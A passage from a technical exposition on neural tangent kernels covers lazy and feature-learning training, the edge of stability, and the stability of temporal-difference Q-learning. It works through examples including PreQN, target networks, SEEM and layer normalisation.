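Learning a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ takes roughly $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, by which time the bound is $\delta/\lambda$ times the initial error. A forecast is therefore reliable only for patterns with eigenvalues well above $\delta$. With the earlier eigenvalues of 10, 1 and 0.01, a kernel change of 1% of the largest eigenvalue gives $\delta = 0.1$. The bound is then 1% of the initial error for the fastest pattern and 10% for the second, but 10 times the initial error for the slowest, which is too loose to be useful.

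The matrix must also cover all the training inputs. A matrix computed on 256 probe states cannot predict the errors on those states while the agent trains on thousands of others.

### Lazy training and feature learning

In the lazy regime, the parameters barely move during training and the kernel stays almost constant. In the feature-learning or rich regime, the hidden activations adapt to the task and the kernel changes with them. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that laziness comes from the scale of the model's output, and that making the network very wide is only one way to produce it.

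A model with two parameters and one input shows why. Let $F=\alpha(uv-1)$, with $u=v=1$ at the start and a training target of 1. The kernel has a single entry, $\alpha^2(u^2+v^2)$, which starts at $2\alpha^2$. Training keeps $u$ and $v$ equal and stops when $uv=1+1/\alpha$, so the kernel grows by a fraction $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha=1$ the kernel doubles and each parameter grows by 41%, while with $\alpha=100$ the increases are 1% and 0.5%. When the multiplier $\alpha$ is larger, a smaller parameter change is enough to fit the target, so the gradients change by a smaller fraction.

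For squared loss, Chizat and colleagues give a general condition for laziness:

$$\|f-y\|\;\frac{\|\nabla^2_\theta f\|}{\|\nabla_\theta f\|^2}\ \ll\ 1.$$

The left side is the initial error times the size of the output's second derivatives, divided by the squared size of its first derivatives. In the toy model it equals $1/(2\alpha)$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The guarantee also weakens with time, because the bound on the gap between a network and its linearised copy grows with the square of the number of steps. Large initial weights act like a large multiplier. In a ReLU network with $q$ layers and no biases, doubling all the weights multiplies the output by $2^q$, so training becomes lazier as long as the initial output stays small, for instance because the model subtracts its output at initialisation.

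Width affects the same condition. In a two-layer network whose output is $1/\sqrt m$ times a sum over $m$ hidden units, the left side shrinks as $m$ grows. If the factor is $1/m$ instead, the left side need not shrink, and the hidden units keep moving at any width. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extended this to a family of parameterisations, which are rules for how initial weights, multipliers and learning rates scale with width. They proved that every stable, non-trivial rule in the family leads to either feature learning or kernel training in the infinite-width limit, but not both. With PyTorch's default initialisation, stability requires the learning rate to shrink in proportion to one over the width, and this leads to the kernel limit. Yang and Hu's alternative, the maximal update parameterisation, starts the output weights at a size of about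 $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt m$, and the network learns features in the limit. The theorem concerns the limit, so a finite network with default settings can still learn features.

Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, experimentally located the boundary between the two regimes by varying the output multiplier over 11 orders of magnitude. The multiplier at the boundary was proportional to $1/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the network's width, so a network 100 times wider becomes lazy at a multiplier ten times smaller.

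A wide network's kernel can still move during training if the network is also deep. In *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional and fully connected networks to tell aeroplanes from frogs in 2,048 CIFAR-10 images. They measured the cosine similarity between the kernel matrices before and after training, treating each matrix as one long vector. The similarity generally fell as the ratio of depth to width rose, even in the ordered phase, where the initial kernel hardly varied between random initialisations. A kernel that starts close to its infinite-width value can therefore still move a lot in training. However, deep networks in this phase also train slowly, which gives their kernels more steps in which to move.

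### Three tests for a changing kernel

The simplest test compares the kernel matrices of two checkpoints on the same inputs. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, define the kernel distance as one minus the cosine:

$$1-\frac{\langle K,K'\rangle}{\|K\|\,\|K'\|}.$$

The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and each norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The distance doesn't measure overall growth. If the kernel doubles, the distance is zero, but the network learns every pattern twice as fast and the largest safe learning rate halves. The relative change $\|K'-K\|/\|K\|$ does include growth. In the convolutional networks with the lowest depth-to-width ratios, Matveev and colleagues found almost no rotation but a relative change of order one, which means the kernel changed mostly in size.

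Both numbers mostly reflect the largest eigenvalues, so they are poor at detecting a loss of rank. For example, the kernel of the earlier batch of 256 gradients of length 1, with pairwise cosines of 0.9, has one eigenvalue of 230.5 and 255 eigenvalues of 0.1. If all the small eigenvalues fell to zero, the exact rank would drop from 256 to 1, but the kernel distance would be only 0.00002 and the relative change 0.7%. Anyone tracking rank should also compare the eigenvalues themselves.

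A second test measures whether the kernel is turning towards the targets. Kernel-target alignment is

$$\frac{y^\top K y}{\|y\|^2\,\|K\|},$$

the cosine between $K$ and the matrix $yy^\top$. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, also compute the share of the targets along each eigenvector, $(y\cdot v_i)^2/\|y\|^2$. These shares add up to 1 and show whether the targets lie among the fast or the slow patterns. Partway through training, the current errors are more informative than $y$, because the errors drive the next step.

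The most direct test is to replace the network at a checkpoint with its first-order Taylor expansion there, then train both versions on the same batches and targets. If their outputs on held-out inputs stay close for 5,000 steps, one could have predicted those steps from the kernel at that checkpoint. The test compares outputs rather than accuracy because two models can be equally accurate and make different mistakes.

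### Experiments from 2018 to 2021

Chizat and colleagues trained widened image classifiers on CIFAR-10, once normally and once with their outputs multiplied by ten million, which made the networks effectively linear in their parameters. Linearising reduced test accuracy from 91.0% to 56.7% for a ResNet and from 89.7% to 61.7% for a VGG network. The linearised networks reached only 55.0% and 61.0%, respectively, on their training data, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to poor conditioning. Much of the gap may therefore come from slow optimisation rather than worse features. They also cite a linearised network with a specially designed architecture that reached 77.4% test accuracy.

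In Geiger and colleagues' tests, fully connected networks usually generalised better in the lazy regime, while convolutional networks generalised better when they learned features.

Fort and colleagues tested when in training a useful kernel appears. They trained a 20-layer ResNet normally up to some epoch, then linearised it and continued training the linear model. Linearising after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the test error of linearising at initialisation. Linearising after 30 to 90 epochs matched the result of 200 epochs of normal training, even though the kernel was still changing. The comparison slightly favours the linear models, because Fort and colleagues stopped each one at its lowest test error. The kernel changed fastest in the first two or three epochs and then kept changing at a slower, steady rate, even in a run with a constant learning rate.

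Several studies explain why the kernel turns towards the targets. In the two-layer linear network that Jiang and colleagues analyse, small initial weights soon settle into a simple form in which the outputs on the training set are $c\,v$, for a number $c$ and a vector $v$, and the kernel is

$$K=c^2X^\top X+vv^\top,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the inputs. Once the network fits the targets, $v=y/c$, and the second term becomes $yy^\top/c^2$. Fitting the data has added a component to the kernel that points exactly along the targets.

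*Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (2021) describes a case where this turn comes before most of the learning. The kernel alignment of ReLU networks rose early and levelled off before the loss fell, and a wide ResNet's final kernel predicted the trained network's outputs well. The effect was weaker on ordinary images than on whitened ones, in which the correlations between pixel values have been removed. Shan and Bordelon (2021), in *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, found that in nonlinear networks with several outputs, each output's kernel aligns best with that output's target. A kernel averaged over a Q-network's actions could hide such differences.

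### Fine-tuning is lazier than training from scratch

Recent work has looked for near-constant kernels in large pretrained models. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) fine-tuned the language model LLaMA 3-8B on multiple-choice science questions for four epochs. It measured the kernel's similarity to its starting value at five text positions and four network depths. Between the first and fourth epochs, this similarity changed by 0.0015 on average, and by less than 0.002 in 19 of the 20 cases. The kernel had already moved during the first epoch, by an amount that depended on the task, and the paper does not claim that training is exactly lazy. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) similarly reports that the kernel changes in size during fine-tuning but largely keeps its direction. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) deliberately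 makes training lazy by penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights.

A kernel can also settle when training starts from less favourable conditions. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked a vision transformer's kernel over 800 epochs. The kernel changed sharply during the first 50 epochs and very little after about 200. The measurement used only ten training points. Like the language-model results, it shows that the dominant part of the kernel settled, but the small eigenvalues that determine rank may still have changed.

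### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

With a constant kernel, a learning rate $\eta$ above $2/\lambda_{\max}$ makes the errors grow without limit. Real networks often keep learning above this threshold. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks on the full dataset at every step and tracked the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian. The sharpness tended to rise until it reached $2/\eta$, a pattern they call progressive sharpening. It then hovered at or slightly above that value. In this regime, which they call the edge of stability, the loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods.

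Training can be very slow when the step size is small enough to avoid the edge. In one experiment, the sharpness of a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 with almost infinitesimal steps rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. A constant learning rate would have had to be below 0.0009 to stay stable throughout, and training would have taken at least 16,622 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, which puts the edge at a sharpness of 12.5, training took 329 steps.

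When the loss is half the summed squared error, the kernel's top eigenvalue closely follows the sharpness and also stays near $2/\eta$, or near $2n/\eta$ if the loss is averaged over $n$ inputs. With cross-entropy, the sharpness falls late in training as predictions grow confident, but the kernel's top eigenvalue continues to rise.

The two-parameter model shows how a network can survive overshooting. Let $f=uv$ with a target of 1, and start at $u=3$ and $v=0.4$, so that the error $r=uv-1$ is 0.2 and the kernel is $u^2+v^2=9.16$. At $\eta=0.3$ the limit on the kernel is 6.67, and a linearised copy would diverge, with an error of about 30 after nine steps. In the real model, the error alternates in sign and grows to 2.2 over five steps, then falls below 0.01 by the ninth. The kernel ends near 3.3. Each step changes the imbalance between the two parameters by an exact factor:

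$$u'^2-v'^2=(u^2-v^2)\,(1-\eta^2r^2).$$

As long as $\eta|r|$ is below 1, as it is here, overshooting makes the parameters more equal. Among the solutions with $uv=1$, those with more equal parameters have a smaller kernel, so the model ends up at a solution where the step size is small enough for stable training.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, build on a general version of this argument. Suppose the parameters bounce back and forth by a distance $x$ along the Hessian's top eigenvector $q$, around a point where the sharpness is $S$. To third order in the loss, the gradient is

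$$\nabla\mathcal L+x\,S\,q+\tfrac12x^2\,\nabla S.$$

The middle term changes sign with $x$ and averages out, but the last term does not, so gradient descent drifts towards lower sharpness while it oscillates. The equations for the smoothed path accurately predicted long stretches of the loss curves of real networks. The derivation is informal, covers only full-batch training, and does not explain why the sharpness rises to begin with. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that most earlier analyses explain only what happens near the edge, and proposes that a relation between consecutive steps drives training to the edge from any starting point.

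Progressive sharpening does not occur in every network. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues saw less of it in wider or shallower networks and on easier tasks. In *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep neural networks* (2023), the sharpness of fully connected networks fell early in training in the lazy regime and rose to the edge of stability in the feature-learning regime.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained small networks with ten optimisers and a wide range of learning rates. Sharpness ended below its initial value at low learning rates, rose at medium ones and reached the edge of stability at high ones. Some of this difference comes from how far each run got, since every run had 200,000 steps and the slowest covered only the beginning of the path. Except near the edge, the choice of optimiser hardly mattered once Lee and Lee adjusted the learning rate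 for momentum.

With mini-batches, the top eigenvalue usually settles below $2/\eta$. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) found that the average curvature of each mini-batch's loss along that batch's own gradient reaches $2/\eta$ instead. The gap between this curvature and the full-data sharpness was larger for smaller batches. Training can therefore be close to instability even when the full-data eigenvalue is well below $2/\eta$.

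### When a large top eigenvalue is a warning

In many healthy runs, the top eigenvalue sits near the edge of stability, so a rise in it and the accompanying rise in condition number are weak evidence of trouble on their own. The learning rate also sets where the eigenvalue settles. Two full-batch runs with learning rates of 0.01 and 0.02 may end with top eigenvalues near 200 and 100, so the first has twice the condition number even if their small eigenvalues are identical. Lowering the learning rate partway through a run can raise the condition number in the same way, because the sharpness then climbs towards the new, higher edge.

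The large learning rates that push a network to the edge of stability may also improve its kernel. Jiang and colleagues trained networks to the same loss with different learning rates, and larger rates produced kernels that were better aligned with the targets. Alignment rose fastest while the sharpness was falling. In one run, alignment rose by 0.0048 per step over six steps of falling sharpness, then fell by 0.0014 per step over the next 15 as the sharpness rose. In their two-layer linear network, the relative sizes of the eigenvalues barely differed between learning rates, so effective rank would not have shown the improvement.

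A large eigenvalue is a stronger sign of trouble when the loss no longer recovers from its spikes, or when the condition number is rising because the small eigenvalues are shrinking. Plotting the largest and smallest eigenvalues separately, next to $2/\eta$, distinguishes these cases from ordinary sharpening. For Adam, locating the edge of stability requires $JDJ^\top$, because the top eigenvalue of $K$ alone is not enough. These experiments all used fixed targets, so they do not show that a TD learner would recover from the same overshoot.

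### What a moving kernel explains

The kernel does not need to stay constant if it is recomputed at each step. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) computes it from the current parameters and writes the change in a model's log-probabilities as a kernel term plus a remainder of second order in the learning rate. In the toy model, the formula predicts an error of $-0.350$ on the first step, and the actual error is $-0.345$. At the height of the oscillation, it predicts $-2.68$, and the actual error is $-2.15$. The predicted direction is still right, but the overshoot is exaggerated, so even one-step predictions need checking near the edge.

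Critics object that this describes learning without explaining it, because the formula doesn't determine the next kernel. The *Pre-Strings Lectures* conclude that training through a frozen kernel "cannot be the crux of deep learning". Yang and Hu offer evidence from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a language model. In the constant-kernel limit the embeddings stayed essentially random, whereas in their feature-learning limit the names of cities and states separated into groups. The feature-learning limit also did better than the kernel limit at word analogies and at learning to recognise characters from a few examples. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) adds that when the initial kernel suits the task poorly, a kernel that moves towards the target function can greatly reduce the data a network needs.

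Defenders of the theory reply that a network with a constant kernel can still learn some kinds of features. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* proposes a definition under which features in the lazy regime reflect correlations in the data and change during training, even though each unit's activation stays close to its initial value. This weakens the claim that lazy networks learn no features, but it does not explain the large accuracy gaps between ordinary convolutional networks and their linearised copies.

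A moving kernel doesn't guarantee useful features. Matveev and colleagues trained fully connected networks initialized in the chaotic phase. As the depth-to-width ratio rose, the kernel rotated more and test accuracy fell to chance.

The critics' objection matters most for predictions. Someone who concludes from a low-rank kernel that a network will still be unable to change certain outputs after another million steps needs evidence about how the kernel changes during training. Comparing two checkpoints from the same run is an easier way to get that evidence than using any current theory.

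## Redo the stability calculation for temporal-difference learning

The step-size limit $2/\lambda_{\max}$ and the rate at which each error pattern shrinks are both calculated assuming fixed targets. In TD learning, each step also moves the targets, so whether the errors shrink depends on the kernel, the discount factor, the transitions between states, and how often each state appears in the data. TD learning can converge with one critic and diverge with another even when their kernels have identical eigenvalues.

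### The matrix that takes the kernel's place

Achiam and colleagues start from the average update over the replay buffer. Let $\rho_i$ be the share of the buffer that state-action pair $i$ takes up, and let $\delta_i$ be its expected TD error, also known as the Bellman error. The average step is

$$\theta'=\theta+\eta\sum_i\rho_i\,\delta_i\,\nabla_\theta Q_i.$$

Inserting this into the first-order Taylor expansion of $Q_j$ gives $Q'_j\approx Q_j+\eta\sum_i K_{ji}\,\rho_i\,\delta_i$, and for all pairs at once

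$$Q'\approx Q+\eta\,K D\,(\mathcal{T}Q-Q).$$

$D$ is a diagonal matrix of the shares $\rho_i$, and $\mathcal{T}Q$ is the vector of targets (expected reward plus the discounted value of the best next action). Each update adds the product of the step size, the kernel $K$, the data distribution $D$ and the Bellman error to the old values. Function approximation enters through $K$, off-policy data through $D$ and bootstrapping through $\mathcal{T}$. Reinforcement learning researchers call these three the deadly triad because value estimates can diverge when an algorithm combines them.

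To find out whether errors shrink, suppose that the best next actions stay the same for a while. The targets are then $r+\gamma PQ$, where row $i$ of $P$ holds the probabilities of the pairs that can follow pair $i$. Let $e$ be the distance of the current values from the solution, at which values and targets agree. The Bellman error equals $-(I-\gamma P)\,e$, so

$$e'\approx(I-\eta M)\,e,\qquad M=KD(I-\gamma P).$$

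$M$ determines whether errors shrink or grow, as $K$ did for fixed targets. If all the eigenvalues of $M$ have positive real parts, every error decays to zero when the steps are small enough. If any eigenvalue has a negative real part, some error grows at every step size.

Weighting the data does not by itself prevent convergence. $KD$ has the same eigenvalues as $D^{1/2}KD^{1/2}$, which is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so regression on fixed targets converges under any weighting that includes every pair, provided $K$ has full rank. The factor $I-\gamma P$ removes this guarantee because $M$ is generally not symmetric, and its eigenvalues can be negative or complex even when those of $K$ are all positive. Complex eigenvalues make the errors spiral, and the step size then has to stay below $2\,\mathrm{Re}(\mu)/|\mu|^2$ for each eigenvalue $\mu$.

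### Same eigenvalues, opposite outcomes

Take two states that both lead to state 2, with all rewards zero, so the correct values are zero. The discount is 0.9, and state 1 makes up 90% of the data. Then

$$D(I-\gamma P)=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.9\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&-0.81\\0&0.01\end{pmatrix}.$$

Compare two critics with the kernels

$$K_A=\begin{pmatrix}1.1&2\\2&4.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad K_B=\begin{pmatrix}4.1&2\\2&1.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

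Both have trace 5.2 and determinant 0.51, so both have eigenvalues 5.1 and 0.1 and a condition number of 51. Multiplying each by the matrix above gives

$$M_A=\begin{pmatrix}0.99&-0.871\\1.8&-1.579\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_B=\begin{pmatrix}3.69&-3.301\\1.8&-1.609\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both products have determinant $0.51\times0.009=0.00459$, but $M_A$ has trace $-0.589$ and $M_B$ has trace 2.081. The eigenvalues follow from the trace and determinant.

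| Eigenvalues of | Kernel A | Kernel B |
|---|---|---|
| $K$ | 5.1 and 0.1 | 5.1 and 0.1 |
| $KD$ (fixed targets) | 1.366 and 0.034 | 3.788 and 0.012 |
| $M$ (TD learning) | −0.581 and −0.008 | 2.079 and 0.002 |

With fixed targets both critics converge. Under TD learning kernel A diverges at every step size, while kernel B converges for small steps.

The transition from state 1 to state 2 explains why. Under kernel A, a step on state 1 that raises its value by 1.1 also raises the value of state 2 by 2. The target for state 1 then rises by $0.9\times2=1.8$, so the gap between the target and the prediction widens. Under kernel B, the prediction rises by 4.1 while the target still rises by 1.8.

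The values start at 0 and 1, which gives a TD error of 0.9 on state 1. After one step with $\eta=0.1$, kernel A gives values of 0.087 and 1.158, and the TD error rises to 0.955. Kernel B gives values of 0.330 and 1.161, and the TD error falls to 0.715.

Kernel B also moves the value of state 2 the wrong way at first. The value climbs from 1 to about 1.76 within 30 steps, and takes about 23,000 steps to fall to 0.01. A TD critic's error can grow for a while even when training is stable, because the eigenvectors of $M$ are not perpendicular. With fixed targets and a symmetric matrix, small steps never lengthen the error vector.

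The slow final decay comes from the discount. If all values are too high by the same amount, the targets are too high by $\gamma$ times that amount, so only the fraction $1-\gamma$ of the error drives the correction. *Stability and Sensitivity Analysis of Relative Temporal-Difference Learning* (2026) likewise lists ill-conditioning of the TD matrix as one reason for very slow convergence when the discount is close to one. The condition number of $K$ does not include this effect.

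### Achiam and colleagues' condition for contraction

An update is a contraction if it brings any two sets of values closer together by at least a fixed factor, and repeated contractions lead to a single solution. Achiam and colleagues measure closeness by the largest difference in any one value. For a constant kernel, they prove that the TD update is a contraction if every pair $i$ satisfies

$$\eta K_{ii}\rho_i<1\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1+\gamma)\sum_{j\ne i}|K_{ij}|\,\rho_j\ \le\ (1-\gamma)\,K_{ii}\,\rho_i.$$

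The proof needs a strict inequality in the second condition, because with equality it shows only that differences do not grow. Unlike the eigenvalue calculation, this result holds even if the best next action changes, because taking a maximum over actions never enlarges the largest difference.

They call the second condition "extremely restrictive". At a discount of 0.99, the weighted off-diagonal entries in each row must sum to less than about 0.5% of the weighted diagonal entry. In a buffer of 256 equally common pairs, the average off-diagonal entry must be below 0.002% of the diagonal one. Every pair must also appear in the data. A critic that met these conditions would hardly generalise.

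The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Kernel B violates it badly, since for state 2 the left side is 3.42 and the right side 0.011, and yet it converges. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of analysis may not explain why linear TD learning works in practice. They use it to identify four ways in which Q-learning can fail:

- The step is so large that the linear approximation breaks down, and the values no longer move as the formula predicts.
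- The approximation holds, but the step overshoots the targets, which violates the first condition.
- Large off-diagonal kernel entries cause over-generalisation, which violates the second condition.
- Pairs missing from the data cause extrapolation error.

These failures can trigger one another, so a diverging run does not necessarily show which came first. Achiam and colleagues also suggest why common remedies help, though these remedies do not address the kernel. Better exploration reduces the number of missing pairs. Target networks and clipped errors slow the spread of bad updates, which leaves time for averaging and new data to correct them.

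### PreQN cancels the kernel within each batch

Their algorithm, Preconditioned Q-Networks (PreQN), does address it. For each minibatch, it computes the kernel matrix and solves $Kz=\delta$ by least squares. It then uses $z$ in place of the TD errors:

$$\theta'=\theta+\eta\sum_i z_i\,\nabla_\theta Q_i.$$

The values in the batch change by about $\eta Kz=\eta\delta$, so each moves the same fraction of the way to its target, as in tabular learning. If both states are in the batch, the TD matrix in the two-state example is then $I-\gamma P$ with either kernel. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.1, so both critics converge.

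Solving for $z$ divides each error pattern by its eigenvalue, so patterns with small eigenvalues need large parameter steps. PreQN therefore shortens the step until the batch's values actually change in nearly the same direction as the TD errors, with a cosine of at least 0.97. When both calculations use the same samples, the method is equivalent to natural-gradient Q-learning, which appeared stable without target networks in a 2018 study by Knight and Lerner.

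Achiam and colleagues tested PreQN on five simulated robot-control tasks with seven random seeds each. PreQN used one Q-network, no target network and plain gradient steps. Overall it did about as well as TD3 and SAC, two standard continuous-control algorithms that use all the usual stabilising techniques. It did better on Swimmer and Ant and worse on Hopper. It ran more than 50% slower than SAC because it needs a separate gradient for every pair in the batch.

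These results are for sine activations. With ReLU, PreQN sometimes diverged, and lowering the learning rate fixed this but clearly hurt performance. One likely reason for the divergence is that PreQN controls the values in the batch, but the next states used to compute the targets are mostly outside it.

Achiam and colleagues chose sine after measuring the kernels of untrained networks on 1,000 state-action pairs from each of three tasks. Off-diagonal entries grew relative to diagonal ones as networks got deeper, while width had no clear effect. ReLU networks tended to have the largest diagonal entries and the largest off-diagonal entries relative to them. Sine networks also had large diagonal entries, but their off-diagonal entries were relatively small. As expected from the kernel measurements, TD3's updates pointed more directly at their targets with sine than with ReLU, but TD3 generally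 scored lower with sine. Its settings had not been retuned, so the comparison does not show whether the more diagonal kernel was itself a disadvantage.

### On-policy data

If the data come from the policy under evaluation, and the shares $\rho$ match the long-run frequency of each state, TD learning with a constant full-rank kernel is stable. For any pattern of values $x$,

$$x^\top D(I-\gamma P)\,x\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\sum_i\rho_i x_i^2.$$

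This holds because moving one step along the chain leaves the distribution of states unchanged, so the mean square of the next values cannot exceed that of the current ones. The inequality guarantees that every eigenvalue of $M$ has a positive real part for any positive-definite $K$. Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, give the corresponding argument for linear critics and note that it fails for off-policy data without further assumptions.

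In the example, temporal-difference learning with kernel A becomes stable once state 1 makes up less than about 37% of the data, even though the network and its kernel stay the same. An agent that starts in state 1 and takes ten steps per episode would produce shares of 0.1 for state 1 and 0.9 for state 2. The eigenvalues of $M_A$ are then 0.283 and 0.016, both positive, so learning is stable.

Below about 33%, every positive-definite kernel is stable in this example. The data therefore do not have to match the policy exactly, but the amount of mismatch allowed depends on the discount and the transitions. Q-learning cannot rely on fully on-policy data, because it evaluates the best actions while the agent also explores others.

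The gradients of a real network also change as its parameters move, which complicates the calculation. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) splits the derivative of the average TD update into two parts. The first contains products of first derivatives and has the same non-zero eigenvalues as $-M$. The second multiplies the TD errors by the network's second derivatives, which the kernel does not contain. On-policy data control only the first part.

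### Target networks

A target network turns TD learning into a series of regressions. Suppose that it stays frozen for $k$ steps. Fixed targets leave a part $G=(I-\eta KD)^k$ of the fitting error, so over the whole period

$$e_{\text{new}}=\gamma Pe+G\,(I-\gamma P)\,e.$$

With $k=1$ this is ordinary TD learning. As $k$ grows, $G$ approaches zero if the kernel has full rank and the data include all the pairs. In the limit only $\gamma Pe$ remains, so each refresh reduces the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous value.

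The slowest pattern determines how long the target network must stay fixed. At $\eta=0.1$, training with kernel A still diverges if the target network refreshes every 114 steps or fewer, but converges if it refreshes every 115 or more. With 500 steps between refreshes, each refresh multiplies the slowest error by 0.88. A moving average of the parameters has a similar effect under a constant full-rank kernel if the average moves much more slowly than the critic fits its targets.

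Rank matters here in a way that it did not for ordinary TD learning. Subtract 0.1 from both diagonal entries of kernel A, and the result is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 5 and 0. This is the kernel of a critic with a single parameter $w$ and values $w$ and $2w$. Such a critic cannot fit both targets, and the best compromise multiplies $w$ by $1.98/1.3\approx1.52$ at every refresh. It diverges no matter how long the targets stay frozen. The small eigenvalue of 0.1 is what allows a target network to rescue kernel A.

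Fellows and colleagues show more generally that target networks with a suitable refresh interval can produce convergence where ordinary TD learning diverges, including with nonlinear critics and off-policy data. They add a form of $\ell_2$ regularisation so that their main stability assumption holds. They also find that target networks have no such benefit if the step size decays to zero. The formula above shows why. For fixed $k$ and very small $\eta$, $G$ is close to $I-k\eta KD$, and the update reduces to $(I-k\eta M)\,e$, which is ordinary TD learning with a step $k$ times as long.

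*Deep Q-learning* (Varga, Kulcsár and Haghir Chehreghani, 2022) uses a simpler model that follows one transition at a time. $\Theta_1$ is the kernel value of the current state-action pair with itself, and $\Theta_2$ is its kernel value with the next pair. The system has eigenvalues 0 and $\gamma\Theta_2-\Theta_1$, so the TD error shrinks if $\Theta_1>\gamma\Theta_2$. For a network learning CartPole, $\Theta_2$ was mostly between 0.8 and 1.2 times $\Theta_1$. With a discount of 0.99, values above about 1.01 times $\Theta_1$ would violate the condition.

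Varga and colleagues represent a target network by setting $\Theta_2$ to zero, which makes their system stable for any positive $\Theta_1$. This describes the steps between refreshes but not the refreshes, which can still cause divergence, as they do with kernel A. They propose replacing the target network with a controller that adds an artificial reward to each TD error. On CartPole and two other small control tasks, the controller did about as well as Q-learning with a target network. The controller allows for a range of kernel values fixed in advance, so two of its three versions don't recompute the kernel at every step.

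### Self-excitation in offline Q-learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed dataset without further interaction, so nothing corrects a critic that overvalues actions missing from the data. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, turn the stability calculation into a measurement for this setting. Let $X$ be the state-action pairs in the dataset and $X^*$ the next states paired with the critic's preferred actions. The TD errors $u$ then follow

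$$u'=(I+\eta A)\,u,\qquad A=\gamma K(X^*,X)-K(X,X).$$

The Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure (SEEM) is the largest eigenvalue of $A$, and a positive value predicts divergence. In the two-state example, $A$ has the same eigenvalues as $-M$ once the data shares are included, so SEEM is 0.58 for kernel A and −0.002 for kernel B. "Self-excitation" refers to the feedback in kernel A, where raising a prediction raises its target by a larger amount.

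The calculation assumes very small steps and no target network. It also assumes that, after some point in training, the preferred actions settle and the kernel changes only in overall size. Yue and colleagues observed both behaviors in three-layer critics on standard offline benchmarks, where the preferred actions drifted to the edge of the allowed range. They could not explain why this settling occurs.

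In their tests, runs with higher discount factors had a positive SEEM and went on to diverge. Within single runs, values stayed stable until SEEM rose to a large positive number, and then both increased together. SEEM was therefore more useful for explaining divergence than for giving early warning of it.

The theory also predicts how fast values grow. A constant kernel would give exponential growth, but multiplying all the weights of an $L$-layer ReLU network by $c$ multiplies its output by about $c^L$ and its kernel by about $c^{2(L-1)}$. Under plain gradient descent, values therefore grow faster than exponentially and become infinite after a finite number of steps. For a two-layer critic, Yue and colleagues fitted a straight line to the inverse of the error size between steps 450 and 500. The line reached zero at step 605, where the run crashed, but this forecast covered only the last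 hundred or so steps of a run that was already diverging.

Adam limits the size of each parameter's step, so the weights grow in proportion to time $t$ and the values grow like $t^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers. In three-layer critics, the values grew roughly with the cube of time, as predicted.

Yue and colleagues say their analysis does not cover moving-average targets or online learning, because new transitions disturb the direction of the kernel. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence from online training. They trained SAC agents with critics 2,048 units wide, without normalisation, and made four gradient updates per environment step. They automatically stopped any run whose critic loss or values exploded, which happened in 31 of 64 runs on Walker2d and 11 of 32 on Ant.

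They tracked the average size of the values, $|Q|$, rather than the kernel. Ranking runs by how fast the logarithm of $|Q|$ had risen by step 15,000 gave the correct order of stopping for 78% of comparable pairs on Walker2d and 98% on Ant. At that step, the values in a typical Walker2d run that later stopped still had to grow 122-fold before the stop. The share of nearly inactive units predicted the stops no better than chance.

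If $|Q|$ grew exponentially, its logarithm would follow a straight line over time, whereas SEEM predicts a curve that bends downwards for Adam. The curve bent downwards in all 72 stopped runs that Bu and colleagues checked. On Walker2d, extending the early straight line gave a stopping time that was a median of 32,000 steps too early. This is evidence against extrapolating from a constant kernel, but the bend alone does not show that growth follows a power of time.

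The guard stopped all ten runs with the large critics, but none of the 24 Walker2d runs that used ordinary critics of 256 units per layer and smaller batches at 16 updates per step. The divergence appeared when both the network and the batch were scaled up, so these results do not show how common it is at standard sizes.

### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) rescales the values in a hidden layer, separately for each input, to a fixed mean and variance. In the two-state example, TD learning fails to converge with kernel A because state 2 has a much longer gradient than state 1. If both gradients had length 1, the two kernels would be the same matrix, with off-diagonal entries of 0.94. A step on state 1 would then raise its target by only $0.9\times0.94=0.85$ times as much as its prediction, and TD learning would converge.

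LayerNorm limits how much gradients grow for extreme inputs, though it does not make them all the same length. Yue and colleagues illustrate this with a wide two-layer ReLU network and a reference input near the origin. Without LayerNorm, a small change in the prediction at the reference input changed the prediction at a distant point about 4.5 times as much. With LayerNorm, the influence was greatest at the reference input and faded with distance. This matters because overvalued actions tend to lie at the edge of the action range, far from most of the data.

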